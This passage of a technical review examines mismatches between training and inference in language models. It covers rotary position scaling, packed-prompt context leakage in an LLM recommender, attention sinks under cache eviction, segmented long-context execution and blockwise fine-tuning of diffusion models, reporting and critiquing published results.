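Meta rescaled LLaMA 3.1's position encoding and also trained the model in six stages on 800 billion tokens to reach a 128,000-token window. The model averaged 57.2 on short benchmarks, slightly above LLaMA3-8B, but Shang and colleagues report that it failed to find sentences hidden in texts longer than about 100,000 tokens.

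*Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of sequence length separately. LLaMA 2 7B was fine-tuned with a raised base on sequences of either 4,000 or 32,000 tokens, with the same total number of tokens in each case. The model trained on the longer sequences found hidden sentences far more often in long texts, and its attention was less spread out. In the other models, retrieval errors tended to occur where attention was most spread out. Together with Chen and colleagues' failed attempt at ordinary fine-tuning, this suggests that training on long text helps most once the frequencies have been adjusted to suit it.

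Zhong and colleagues also compared average attention patterns on 2,048-token inputs. Interpolation shifted them over 20 times as much as YaRN or NTK scaling, which left them almost unchanged. These averages seem to be a poor guide to accuracy, because YaRN and NTK scaling both substantially lowered scores on short benchmarks in Shang and colleagues' tests.

### Reusing trained distances

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduce dual chunk attention in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*. The method keeps the frequencies and weights unchanged and assigns every pair of tokens a distance that occurred in training. They call the resulting models ChunkLlama.

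Take a model with a 10-token window and a 12-token input. The method cuts the input into two chunks of six and numbers the keys 0 to 5 in each. The queries get different indices depending on which chunk they are looking up:

| Chunk that the query looks up | Indices of the six queries in a chunk |
|---|---|
| Its own | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| The previous one | 6, 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 |
| Any earlier one | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

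The first token of the second chunk attends to the token just before it using query index 6 and key index 5, which gives the correct distance of 1. The last token of the input attends to the first using query index 9 and key index 0, so the model treats a distance of 11 as 9. No assigned distance exceeds 9. Each key keeps a single index, so the cache works as usual.

The numbering is less precise at long range. When an input exceeds the training window, the first tokens of all the chunks before the previous one have the same distance from a query in this numbering, so only their content can indicate which came earlier. Within the training window, every pair of tokens keeps its true distance. For LLaMA 2, with chunks of 3,072 tokens, this holds up to a length of 4,096.

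An and colleagues measured the perplexity of LLaMA 2 7B on books without further training. Their versions of the other methods adjust the scaling to the length of the input, so none of them changes the model at 4,096 tokens.

| Method | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 7.87 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Interpolation | 7.87 | 15.11 | over 100 | over 100 |
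| NTK | 7.87 | 26.12 | 58.91 | over 100 |
| NTK with YaRN | 7.87 | 9.82 | 11.74 | 41.57 |
| Dual chunk attention | 7.87 | 7.64 | 7.89 | 15.87 |

This is strong evidence for the "unfamiliar angle" explanation, since the same weights that perform very poorly at 16,384 tokens work well when given only familiar distances. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 37.8 on four question-answering and summarisation tasks, compared with 29.5 for the unmodified model, 37.2 for a model fine-tuned for 32,000 tokens, and 40.7 for one that Meta had trained on 400 billion tokens.

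A model can have low perplexity without using the whole input. When An and colleagues let each token attend only to its own chunk, perplexity stayed very low, but the model could not find a number hidden in another chunk.

### Whether the base limits usable length

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, argue that familiar angles are not enough. A useful query should score a matching token above an irrelevant one. They compare a key that closely resembles the query with a random key, both at distance $m$, and assume that all components of queries and keys are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The expected gap between the two scores is then

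$$2\sigma^2 B(m), \qquad B(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{d/2}\cos(m\theta_i)$$

At distance 0 every cosine is 1 and the gap is largest. As the distance grows, the fast pairs scatter around the circle and roughly cancel, so the gap depends on slow pairs that have not yet turned far. When $B(m)$ drops below zero, the random token outscores the matching one on average. A larger base gives slower pairs and postpones that point, so each length has a smallest workable base:

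| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27,000 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 million | 510 million |

The bound is not strict. LLaMA 2's base of 10,000 is already below the bound for its 4,096-token window. Men and colleagues explain that stacked layers can pass information further than a single layer reaches.

Their best evidence comes from models that use no rotation angles outside the range covered in training. With a base of 500, the slowest of LLaMA 2's pairs completes a turn in about 2,850 tokens, which is within the model's original window. After fine-tuning on 32,000-token text with this base, the model kept its perplexity low up to 128,000 tokens but could not retrieve information from a context of 1,000 tokens. They also designed two sets of frequencies for LLaMA 2 that avoid unfamiliar angles. After the same kind of training, one model recalled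 the right line from a list of about 30,000 tokens 27% of the time, and the other never did. $B(m)$ was negative at many distances only for the model that never recalled the right line.

Training on long text did not remove the limit either. Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token sequences, with a rotary base of 100, and it could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens.

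Unfamiliar angles explain why an unmodified model breaks down just past its window, and why ChunkLlama avoids this without retraining. The bound on the base explains why a model can predict the next word well in long text and still fail to retrieve a distant fact. Both explanations would predict that LongRoPE2's larger factors help, since these make the slow pairs turn even less. In *CoPE*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to address both by gradually clipping the slowest frequencies, and report gains at lengths up to 256,000 tokens.

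### Content against position

Slowing the rotation also has a drawback, which *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) analyses without assuming equal variances. The paper defines two failures. In semantic reversal, a change of position alone flips which of two keys scores higher for a query. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the model to distinguish neighbouring positions.

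Fast pairs reduce insensitivity but make reversals more likely. Over a long context, their combined contribution to a score behaves like random noise with a mean near zero. Suppose the slow pairs favour the right key by 1 and the fast pairs add noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. The preference then reverses at about 8% of distances, or 24% if that standard deviation doubles.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given preference, attention cannot keep both failures within set limits once the context exceeds a certain length. The theorem covers a single attention head in a single layer and holds only under certain conditions, so it does not set a maximum length for a whole model. Unlike the failure at unfamiliar angles, this limit does not depend on which distances occurred in training.

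They then tested which failure dominates in practice, using the queries and keys that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced on 49 long-context task settings. Reasoning tasks mostly ranked as more prone to reversal, and tasks that require retrieving several items as more prone to insensitivity. The two models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The exceptions were three tasks that require finding the item next to a target, which ranked near the top for Qwen and in the lower half for Llama.

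Wu and colleagues also adjusted the fast pairs in selected attention heads without retraining. They weakened these pairs or stopped their rotation in the half of the settings most prone to reversal, and strengthened them in the other half. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These gains are optimistic because, for each setting, they chose the best of several adjustment strengths using the same examples on which they measured the gain. Even so, in about a third of the settings, no adjustment they tried in the chosen direction improved accuracy.

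## A recommender experiment that separates leaked context from position overfitting

Real systems often change a token's visible context and its position index together, which makes it hard to tell how much harm each change does. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) encountered both leaked context and position overfitting with one training method, and corrected them separately, in *Towards An Efficient LLM Training Paradigm for CTR Prediction*. CTR is click-through rate, the share of people who click on an item they are shown. In these experiments, the model predicted whether a user would like a film, CD or e-book from that user's earlier ratings.

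The experiment used a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt lists the user's last 20 items as text, with details such as title and genre, followed by the target item. It ends with a summary token, a special marker whose final internal vector gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The usual training method builds a separate prompt for every target. A user with 1,000 ratings yields 980 prompts, and neighbouring prompts share 19 of their 20 context items, which the model reprocesses each time. Lin and colleagues' alternative, Dynamic Target Isolation (DTI), puts $k$ consecutive targets in one prompt after the first 20 items, with a summary token after each target. Each target also serves as context for the later ones. An attention mask lets each token attend only to the 1,024 tokens before it, which should hold about 20 items. At inference the model still gets one target per prompt,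 because longer prompts would slow the service.

Lin and colleagues estimate that this divides the computation by about $20k/(20+k)$. The factor is 14.3 for 50 targets and can never exceed 20. Training times came fairly close to the estimate:

| Targets per prompt | Estimated speed-up | MovieLens films | Amazon CDs | Amazon Kindle books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69.6 hours | 37.8 hours | 70.5 hours |
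| 10 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 12 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

At 50 targets the measured speed-up was between 11 and 13. Without further changes, however, the models became less accurate as $k$ grew.

### How context leaks through stacked windows

The mask limits what a token can attend to directly, but content from earlier tokens can still reach it through the tokens in its window. Take a window of $N = 2$ earlier tokens, three layers, and a summary token at position 10. In the first layer, the summary token attends to itself and tokens 8 and 9, while token 8 attends to tokens 6 and 7. In the second layer, some content from tokens 6 and 7 therefore reaches the summary token through token 8. In the third layer, content from as far back as token 4 reaches it.

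| After layer | Positions the summary token can draw on in training | At inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–10 | 8–10 |
| 2 | 6–10 | 8–10 |
| 3 | 4–10 | 8–10 |

At inference the prompt starts at token 8, so tokens 4 to 7 are absent. The vector for token 8 also differs from the one in training, because no earlier tokens contribute to it.

A token at layer $l$ can draw on text up to $lN$ tokens back. It can read the vector $N$ places behind it in layer $l-1$, and if that vector draws on text up to $(l-1)N$ tokens further back, the total is $lN$. *LT2* (2026) proves this by induction. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, write the same limit as $L(W-1)$ for $L$ layers, because their window of $W$ tokens includes the token itself.

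Twenty films take up to 701 tokens, or about 35 each, so a prompt with 20 context films and 50 targets has about 2,450 tokens. From the third layer on, the last summary token can draw on all 69 earlier films, compared with 20 at inference. Even in the first layer, its 1,024-token window holds about 29 films, still more than 20.

These are limits on what could leak, and the actual influence of distant tokens may be much smaller. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful reach of stacked windows is proportional to the window size, regardless of the number of layers, because each hop through an intermediate token dilutes the signal and each layer mostly passes on a token's existing vector instead of what attention adds. If attention contributes 5% to 10% at each layer, the influence falls to about 1% at a distance of 1.5 to 2 windows, according to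 the worked figures in *what i've been reading* (2025). For DTI, the leak would extend roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens beyond the window, or 15 to 30 films. The estimate assumes attention is spread evenly over the window, which is seldom true of trained models. DeLise and Cromelin's retrieval tests on the same Llama model, before any fine-tuning, also suggest a leak that is usable but fades with distance.

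Leaked context does harm only because a model trained on packed prompts learns to use older items that are absent at inference. The model trained on separate prompts gets exactly the same 20 items at inference, so the packed model must do worse because of how the two were trained, not because it has less information.

To reduce the leak, Lin and colleagues blend the vector $h_c$ of each context token with that token's initial vector, which contains nothing from other tokens:

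$$h_c \leftarrow \alpha(d)\,h_c^{\text{init}} + \big(1-\alpha(d)\big)\,h_c, \qquad \alpha(d) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-(d-N/2)}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the context token to the target, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ set the weakest and strongest reset. Distant tokens get a stronger reset because more of the information they contain comes from outside the target's window.

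If $d$ counts tokens, as $N$ does, the curve is almost a step function. Suppose $N = 1{,}024$, $y_{\min} = 0$ and $y_{\max} = 0.4$. A token 500 places back keeps its vector almost unchanged, one 512 places back gets a 20% reset, and one 524 places back gets the full 40%. Lin and colleagues do not report the values they used.

The reset weakens everything a token has drawn on, even the earlier words of its own title, which are also available at inference. In addition, a film in the middle of a packed prompt is context for many targets at different distances, and the formula prescribes a different reset for each. Lin and colleagues do not explain how the shared computation handles this.

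### The position of the summary token

At inference, the summary token follows 20 context films and the target, so at 35 tokens per film its index is about 735. In a packed training prompt with 50 targets, the summary tokens have indices from about 735 to 2,450, in steps of 35. Only the first summary token matches the position used at inference, and it accounts for 2% of the training loss. With five targets per prompt, it would account for 20%.

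Lin and colleagues argue that the model overfits to these differences in position. The mechanism is clear with a learned position table, which adds a different vector to each summary token. It is less obvious in Llama, which uses rotary encoding, because moving a summary token together with its whole window does not change its attention scores.

The model may detect position through its stacked attention windows. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) measured the part of each token's internal vector that depends on position in a model with 512-token windows. After the first layer, only the initial tokens had distinct position vectors, and each further layer extended the distinct region by 512 tokens. Information from the start of a sequence therefore spreads forward through the layers, and it could affect a summary token at index 2,450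 differently from one at 735. If the model detects position this way, the position problem is partly another form of leakage. A simpler difference is that later summary tokens have earlier ones in their windows, while the first has none.

The correction removes the position index from the summary tokens and adds a linear distance bias to their attention scores instead:

$$\text{Bias}(p,q) = m\,(p-q)$$

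where $p$ and $q$ are the positions of the summary token and the token it attends to, and $m$ is a slope that Lin and colleagues tune. The method comes from *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), where each attention head has its own fixed slope and the bias lowers the score of distant tokens. With the formula written this way, $m$ has to be negative to have that effect. At $m = -0.01$, a token 500 places back loses 5 points of score, which cuts its weight relative to a neighbouring token to under 1% of what it would otherwise be. Since only the difference $p-q$ matters, the bias is the same for the first summary token and the fiftieth.

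With rotary encoding, the correction has to give the summary token unrotated keys as well as an unrotated query. If only the query is unrotated, each score depends on the key's absolute index, and the original problem returns in another form. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this.

### Accuracy with and without the corrections

Lin and colleagues mainly measure AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen liked item a higher score than a randomly chosen disliked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

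| Targets per prompt | MovieLens, uncorrected | MovieLens, corrected | CDs, uncorrected | CDs, corrected | Kindle, uncorrected | Kindle, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate prompts) | 0.8110 | – | 0.8596 | – | 0.8689 | – |
| 5 | 0.8103 | 0.8118 | 0.8543 | 0.8606 | 0.8685 | 0.8702 |
| 10 | 0.8090 | 0.8101 | 0.8525 | 0.8615 | 0.8670 | 0.8698 |
| 20 | 0.8071 | 0.8102 | 0.8485 | 0.8599 | 0.8669 | 0.8681 |
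| 30 | 0.8048 | 0.8103 | 0.8490 | 0.8581 | 0.8670 | 0.8694 |
| 40 | 0.8051 | 0.8099 | 0.8452 | 0.8608 | 0.8659 | 0.8699 |
| 50 | 0.8043 | 0.8104 | 0.8394 | 0.8601 | 0.8654 | 0.8692 |

The differences look tiny, but Lin and colleagues note that researchers in this field treat a change of 0.001 as significant. They give no results for repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the differences exceed chance variation. As a rough comparison, *LoopFM* (2026) reports five runs of a smaller click model, identical except for their random seeds, with AUCs up to 0.0011 apart. In *FLMNet*, Wang and Du (2026) could not fully explain gaps between their own and published results for several click models, including one of 0.0018.

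By that standard, the corrected models are about as good as the model trained on separate prompts. Their AUCs differ from that model's by −0.0015 to +0.0019, with no trend as $k$ grows, so the small gains on CDs and Kindle books are weak evidence of an improvement. Without the corrections, AUC at 50 targets is lower by 0.0067, 0.0202 and 0.0035, or 3 to 18 times the spread between seeds. The loss of 0.0004 on Kindle books at five targets could easily be chance.

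Packing 50 targets into each prompt, with the same number of prompts per batch, also means about 50 times fewer parameter updates per epoch. This cannot explain most of the performance lost without the corrections, because the corrected models had equally few updates and nearly matched the baseline.

Other scores moved more than AUC. F1 here combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of liked items the model finds.

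| Score | Training | MovieLens | CDs | Kindle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Separate prompts | 0.7657 | 0.8717 | 0.8106 |
| F1 | 50 targets, uncorrected | 0.7042 | 0.8707 | 0.7827 |
| F1 | 50 targets, corrected | 0.7689 | 0.8757 | 0.8047 |
| Log loss | Separate prompts | 0.5242 | 0.4025 | 0.4495 |
| Log loss | 50 targets, uncorrected | 0.5506 | 0.4213 | 0.4721 |
| Log loss | 50 targets, corrected | 0.5251 | 0.3984 | 0.4506 |

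On MovieLens, F1 fell by 0.062, about nine times as much as AUC. Lin and colleagues conclude that the mismatch distorts the predicted probabilities more than the ranking of items. For example, suppose a model scores two liked films at 0.7 and 0.6 and a disliked one at 0.4. If a mismatch lowers every score by 0.25, the ranking stays perfect and AUC stays at 1. But all three scores are then below a cut-off of 0.5, so the model classifies every film as disliked and F1 drops from 1 to 0.

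F1 is a less consistent measure than the MovieLens figure suggests. On CDs, it fell by only 0.001, although CDs had the largest drop in AUC. Log loss, which is calculated from the predicted probabilities, rose by about 5% on all three datasets.

### What the ablation separates

Lin and colleagues also applied each correction alone, on MovieLens and CDs. Correcting only the position problem raised AUC considerably, and they conclude that position overfitting does more harm than the leak. Applying both corrections worked best.

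However, the ablation compares two corrections, and the position correction probably also reduces the leak. The distance bias shifts the summary token's attention towards recent tokens and away from the oldest tokens in the window, which have drawn on the most text from outside it. Some of the benefit credited to correcting position may therefore come from reducing the leak. The reset may also undo only some of the leak's damage. A cleaner test would train on separate prompts with the right context and vary only the summary token's index, or keep the index fixed and vary only how much older text leaks in.

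In a sample training prompt in the paper's appendix, each target's star rating appears just before its summary token, and all 20 labels follow from the rating, with "yes" for four stars or more. A model trained on such prompts could learn to infer the label from the rating, which it would not have at inference. The near-baseline accuracy suggests that the real prompts hid the rating, but Lin and colleagues do not address this.

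### Other recommendation systems

The experiment uses one base model, a history length of 20 items and a single yes-or-no answer per prompt. The model never continues its own output, so the experiment doesn't measure errors that build up during generation. Other recommendation systems give some indication of which findings generalize.

*Merge and Branch* (Zhu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) packs several targets into one training example without creating either mismatch. The model predicts a short code that identifies each target item, and all the targets branch off from one shared history. A mask keeps the branches from attending to one another, and every branch starts from the same position index, directly after the history. Each prediction therefore has the same context and positions as it would in a separate run. With a 700-token history and ten targets of four tokens each, the model processes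 740 tokens instead of 7,040. The drawback is that all ten targets share one history, whereas DTI gives each target its own up-to-date window, which is why its windows overlap and leak.

Pardoe, Daftary and colleagues (2026) also measured a visibility mismatch in *CADET*, a LinkedIn system that predicts ad clicks from a user's past activity. The most recent events may not have reached the server when it has to make a prediction, so the training mask hides everything from the hour before each prediction. When the model could attend to those events in training but not in validation, AUC fell by 0.31%. DTI's uncorrected losses at 50 targets, also relative to the baseline, were 0.83%, 2.35% and 0.40%.

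LinkedIn's mask keeps recent events hidden at every layer. Attention only passes information forward in time, so a token that is at least an hour old cannot contain anything more recent than itself. DTI's mask hides old events, but stacked layers can still carry information from them through the tokens in between.

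## Experiments that withhold context or cached states

Language models train on whole sequences, but software that runs them for hours has to evict old keys and values from the cache to save memory. At inference, the model then lacks access to tokens that were always available in training.

### Sliding windows and attention sinks

The simplest eviction rule keeps the most recent tokens and drops the rest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, applied it to Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room in the cache for 1,024. They also tried two other caches of the same size:

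| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens of the book and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

A perplexity of 5,158 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 5,158 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Its performance began to collapse when the text outgrew the cache and the first token was dropped.

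Missing information cannot be the main cause of the sliding window's higher loss. The opening words of a book hardly help predict its hundredth page, and line breaks contain no information about the book. Yet the line breaks removed all but 0.04 of the 6.86 that the sliding window added to the log loss per token. Xiao and colleagues also ran a slower method that recomputes every state from the most recent tokens at each step. This method uses no more of the text than the sliding window does, and its perplexity stayed about as low as with the first four tokens kept.

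Softmax forces attention weights to add up to one, so a query that matches nothing in the context must still put its attention somewhere. Xiao and colleagues argue that models learn during training to put it on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. They call these tokens attention sinks. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the bottom two layers.

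Evicting a sink inflates the weights that remain, as evicting *Paris* did in the four-token example. If the sink had a weight of 0.6, each remaining token contributes 2.5 times as much to the layer's output as it did in training. This happens in most layers, and each distorted output feeds the next layer. In language models of up to a billion parameters, sinks did not form when attention weights did not have to add up to one, which supports this explanation.

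StreamingLLM, the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, keeps the first four tokens in the cache permanently and slides the window over the rest. They tested different numbers of kept tokens on 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the other models:

| Model | None kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept | 8 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
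| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The damage varies widely between models, and only Llama 2 needed to keep more than one initial token. Xiao and colleagues point out that Llama 2's developers added a start marker before cutting the text into training samples, so most samples began with an arbitrary token. Without a consistent first token, the model may have learned to spread its attention sink over several tokens. StreamingLLM kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens and ran up to 22 times faster per token than recomputing the window.

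### A sink token in pretraining

Training can also prepare a model for eviction. Xiao and colleagues pretrained models with 160 million parameters from scratch, some of them with a learned placeholder token at the start of every training sample. Another model used a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so that the weights can add up to less than one. They then measured perplexity on one book with a 1,024-token cache:

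| Model | None kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Modified softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

With the dedicated sink token, keeping a single cache entry is enough. The gain over the ordinary model is small, 18.01 against 18.49, because this small model never depended much on its first tokens. As the "none kept" column shows, removing the sink token from a model that always had it in training is far worse than removing the first token from an ordinary model. The model trained with two sink tokens needs both. Pretraining with a sink token therefore moves the dependence onto one token that the software can easily keep, but it does not make a model tolerant of eviction in general.

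The result with the modified softmax fits the explanation less well, because that model still relied on its first tokens even though it had another way to dispose of unneeded attention weight.

Adding the sink token did not hurt ordinary performance. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 45.6% with the token and 45.2% without it.

### What the kept tokens do not restore

Keeping a sink lets the model continue producing normal text, but it still loses the evicted content. Xiao and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct about lines at a fixed distance back in a long stream of text. With a 2,048-token cache, accuracy was 86% at a distance of 460 tokens, 75% at 1,840 and zero at 2,300. With a 16,384-token cache, accuracy was 46% at 9,200 tokens, but it dropped from 86% to 78% at 460 tokens.

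Evicted tokens still have some influence because newer cached states drew on them before eviction, just as older films leaked into the recommender's packed prompts. Pang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decouple and Cache* that in video question answering this influence makes the states of recent frames less informative. Their method recomputes the states of the latest frames without the older cache, then combines the two to answer. It beat earlier methods by an average of 2.5% in accuracy without any training. For plain text, the remaining influence seems to matter little, since StreamingLLM matched full recomputation of the window.

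StreamingLLM's rule is now common. According to MIT HAN Lab, it is part of the Hugging Face and NVIDIA inference libraries, and the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 include a sink mechanism. However, in some models the first four tokens are not the right ones to keep. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, lists delimiters and uninformative image patches among the tokens that act as sinks. It also describes a shift since 2025 towards designs that remove sinks, because extreme attention weights can destabilise training and cause problems at low numerical precision. A model without sinks might tolerate a plain sliding window much better.

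### Training and running in segments

StreamingLLM leaves the weights alone and adjusts the cache. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs*, instead retrain the model under the restrictions it will have in use. (They are a different group from the one behind LongRoPE2.) Their model processes text in segments of 4,096 tokens, and two kinds of state cross from one segment to the next:

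- The carried cache holds the keys and values of the previous segment's last 512 tokens. Half of the attention heads can attend to it.
- The retrieved prefix holds 512 keys and values from earlier segments, which a similarity search selects. The other half of the heads can attend to it, but only in 4 of the 32 layers. In the remaining 28 layers, these heads can attend only to the current segment.

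The search uses queries from the end of the previous segment, so a question that first appears in the current segment cannot guide it.

Training uses exactly the same computation, but the gradient is difficult to compute. The loss on each segment depends on the cache from the previous segment, which depends on the cache from the one before it, and so on. Truncated backpropagation through time follows this chain back through $K$ cache updates and treats anything earlier as a constant. Shang and colleagues mostly use $K = 1$, which needs training texts of only 8,192 tokens. They always treat the retrieved prefix as a constant.

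They prove that this procedure computes the exact gradient of an objective $L_K$, the sum of the segment losses with everything beyond $K$ updates held constant. For example, suppose a single parameter $\theta$ produces the first cache $C_1 = \theta$, the second cache $C_2 = \theta C_1$, and the third segment's loss $\theta C_2 = \theta^3$. The full derivative of that loss is $3\theta^2$. With $K = 1$, $C_1$ is held constant, so the loss is $\theta^2 C_1$ and its derivative is $2\theta C_1 = 2\theta^2$. By the theorem, training computes exactly this derivative.

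The theorem gives no bound on the distance from $3\theta^2$ and does not show that a model trained this way will be as good as one with full attention. It follows almost immediately from the definition of $L_K$, which fixes where the gradient stops. Training matches use because both run the same forward computation, and the theorem assumes that they do.

### The aligned and misaligned models

For their central comparison, Shang and colleagues took a version of LLaMA 2 7B with an 80,000-token window. The aligned model had 1,000 steps of fine-tuning in segments. The misaligned model trained with ordinary full attention. They then ran both in segments on books:

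| Length of text | Aligned perplexity | Misaligned perplexity | Misaligned, implied for segments after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 7.18 | 7.16 | – |
| 8,000 | 7.10 | 33.48 | 157 |
| 16,000 | 7.07 | 68.35 | 145 |
| 32,000 | 7.06 | 94.60 | 137 |
| 64,000 | 7.07 | 111.38 | 134 |

At 4,000 tokens there is only one segment and no boundary to cross, so the models score alike. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that each perplexity averages the log loss over all tokens in the text. It suggests that the misaligned model fails about equally badly in every segment after the first, and that its average loss rises because the good first segment makes up a smaller share of a longer text. This is a simpler explanation than that of Shang and colleagues, who describe the model as increasingly unstable at greater lengths.

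Unfamiliar input causes almost all of the failure. When Shang and colleagues trained a model in segments with no carried cache, its perplexity was between 7.15 and 7.18 at every length. The withheld text therefore helps very little in predicting the next word, and a model trained without it does fine.

It is harder to say which unfamiliar feature does the damage, because several differ at once. From the second segment on, the misaligned model meets all of these for the first time:

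- a context that stops a short way back;
- heads that can attend to different parts of the text;
- retrieved states placed as if they came directly before the segment;
- position indices that restart with each segment;
- the loss of the first tokens of the text, which probably served as its attention sink.

Shang and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. They also do not say how long the misaligned model trained or on what text, although the matching scores at 4,000 tokens suggest this made little difference.

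Their other results show that restricting a fully trained model need not be this harmful. On LongBench-E, a collection of long-document tasks, the same base model scored as follows:

| How the model runs | Attention in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Full | 23.38 |
| StreamingLLM, 4 first and 2,044 latest tokens | Full | 21.56 |
| Segments, misaligned | Full | 11.91 |
| Segments, aligned | Segments | 24.17 |

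StreamingLLM also withholds most of the context from a model trained with all of it, but loses only 1.8 points. It keeps the first tokens, which fits the suspicion that the missing attention sink explains much of the misaligned model's collapse. A direct test would add the first four tokens to each segment's prefix and rerun the misaligned model.

The aligned model leads full attention by less than one point, and Shang and colleagues report no repeated runs. On a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 29.8 on a harder version of the benchmark, against 30.0 for full attention. Its practical advantage is that it used about one-sixth of the memory for a 128,000-token prompt.

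As with dual chunk attention, low perplexity does not show that the model uses distant text. Without any retrieved prefix, average perplexity improved slightly, from 7.10 to 7.08, but the LongBench-E score fell from 24.17 to 22.63. Backpropagating through two cache updates instead of one barely changed either measure.

### Diffusion language models trained with future tokens visible

Eviction and segments withhold earlier tokens, but in diffusion language models the tokens missing at inference can be later ones. These models start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, and a token can attend to others on both sides. LLaDA, for example, usually generates in blocks of perhaps 32 tokens and finishes each block before starting the next, so it is autoregressive across blocks.

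Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Blockwise SFT for Diffusion Language Models*, found that the usual way of fine-tuning these models ignores the blocks in which they generate text. Classical supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers, masks a random share of the tokens anywhere in the answer and trains the model to recover them from the rest. If the answer is "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 5 = 29" and training masks both 24s, the model can recover them by subtracting 5 from 29. In use, it has to produce 24 before 29 exists. Classical SFT also masks parts of the earlier text, which is always complete in use.

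Sun and colleagues bound the resulting error in the gradient. Take one block, with $n$ answer tokens before it and $m$ after it, and let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that training masks. Let $g^*$ be the gradient for that block with the earlier text complete and the later text hidden, as in use, and $g$ the gradient under classical training. Then

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[g] - g^*\big\| \;\le\; L_{\text{pre}}\big(1-(1-\pi)^n\big) + L_{\text{suf}}\big(1-\pi^m\big)$$

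The first bracket is the probability that at least one earlier token is masked, and the second is the probability that at least one later token is visible. If neither happens, the two gradients are the same. $L_{\text{pre}}$ and $L_{\text{suf}}$ limit how much each kind of mismatch can change the gradient. Lowering $\pi$ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so no single value makes both small.

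In the experiments, $\pi$ varied at random between almost 0 and 1. The middle block of a 96-token answer has 32 tokens on either side. The earlier 32 are all visible in about 1 training example in 33, and the later 32 are all hidden in about 1 in 33, but both happen together in only about 1 in $10^{20}$. Classical training therefore practically never reproduces the conditions under which the model has to write that block.

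The theorem gives only an upper bound, and nobody has measured its two constants, so the gradient could be badly off but the theorem doesn't show that it is. The proof also requires a single value of each constant to hold for any number of masked or visible tokens. With a few dozen tokens on each side, both brackets are close to 1 for most values of $\pi$, so the bound is roughly $L_{\text{pre}} + L_{\text{suf}}$ and hardly changes with length.

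Blockwise SFT reproduces inference conditions during training. At each step it picks one block, leaves the text before that block unmasked, masks all the text after it and a random share of the block itself, and computes the loss only within the block. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct on maths problems with each method, using the same number of updates and the same computation per update. The scores are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

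| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.1 | 31.7 |
| Classical SFT | 67.7 | 29.6 |
| Best of four other methods | 70.8 | 32.6 |
| Blockwise SFT | 76.0 | 34.2 |

On MATH, the model did worse after classical fine-tuning than with no fine-tuning. Blockwise SFT beat classical fine-tuning by more than the reported spread, which is 1.6 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH. It also stayed ahead when both methods computed the loss on the same total number of tokens, which meant training Blockwise SFT for about three times as many epochs.

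Further experiments link the gain to the match between training and inference. Sun and colleagues trained models with blocks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens and tested each at all four sizes. Accuracy was highest when the training and inference block sizes were the same, and fell as the difference between them grew. Better regularisation alone would not produce this pattern.

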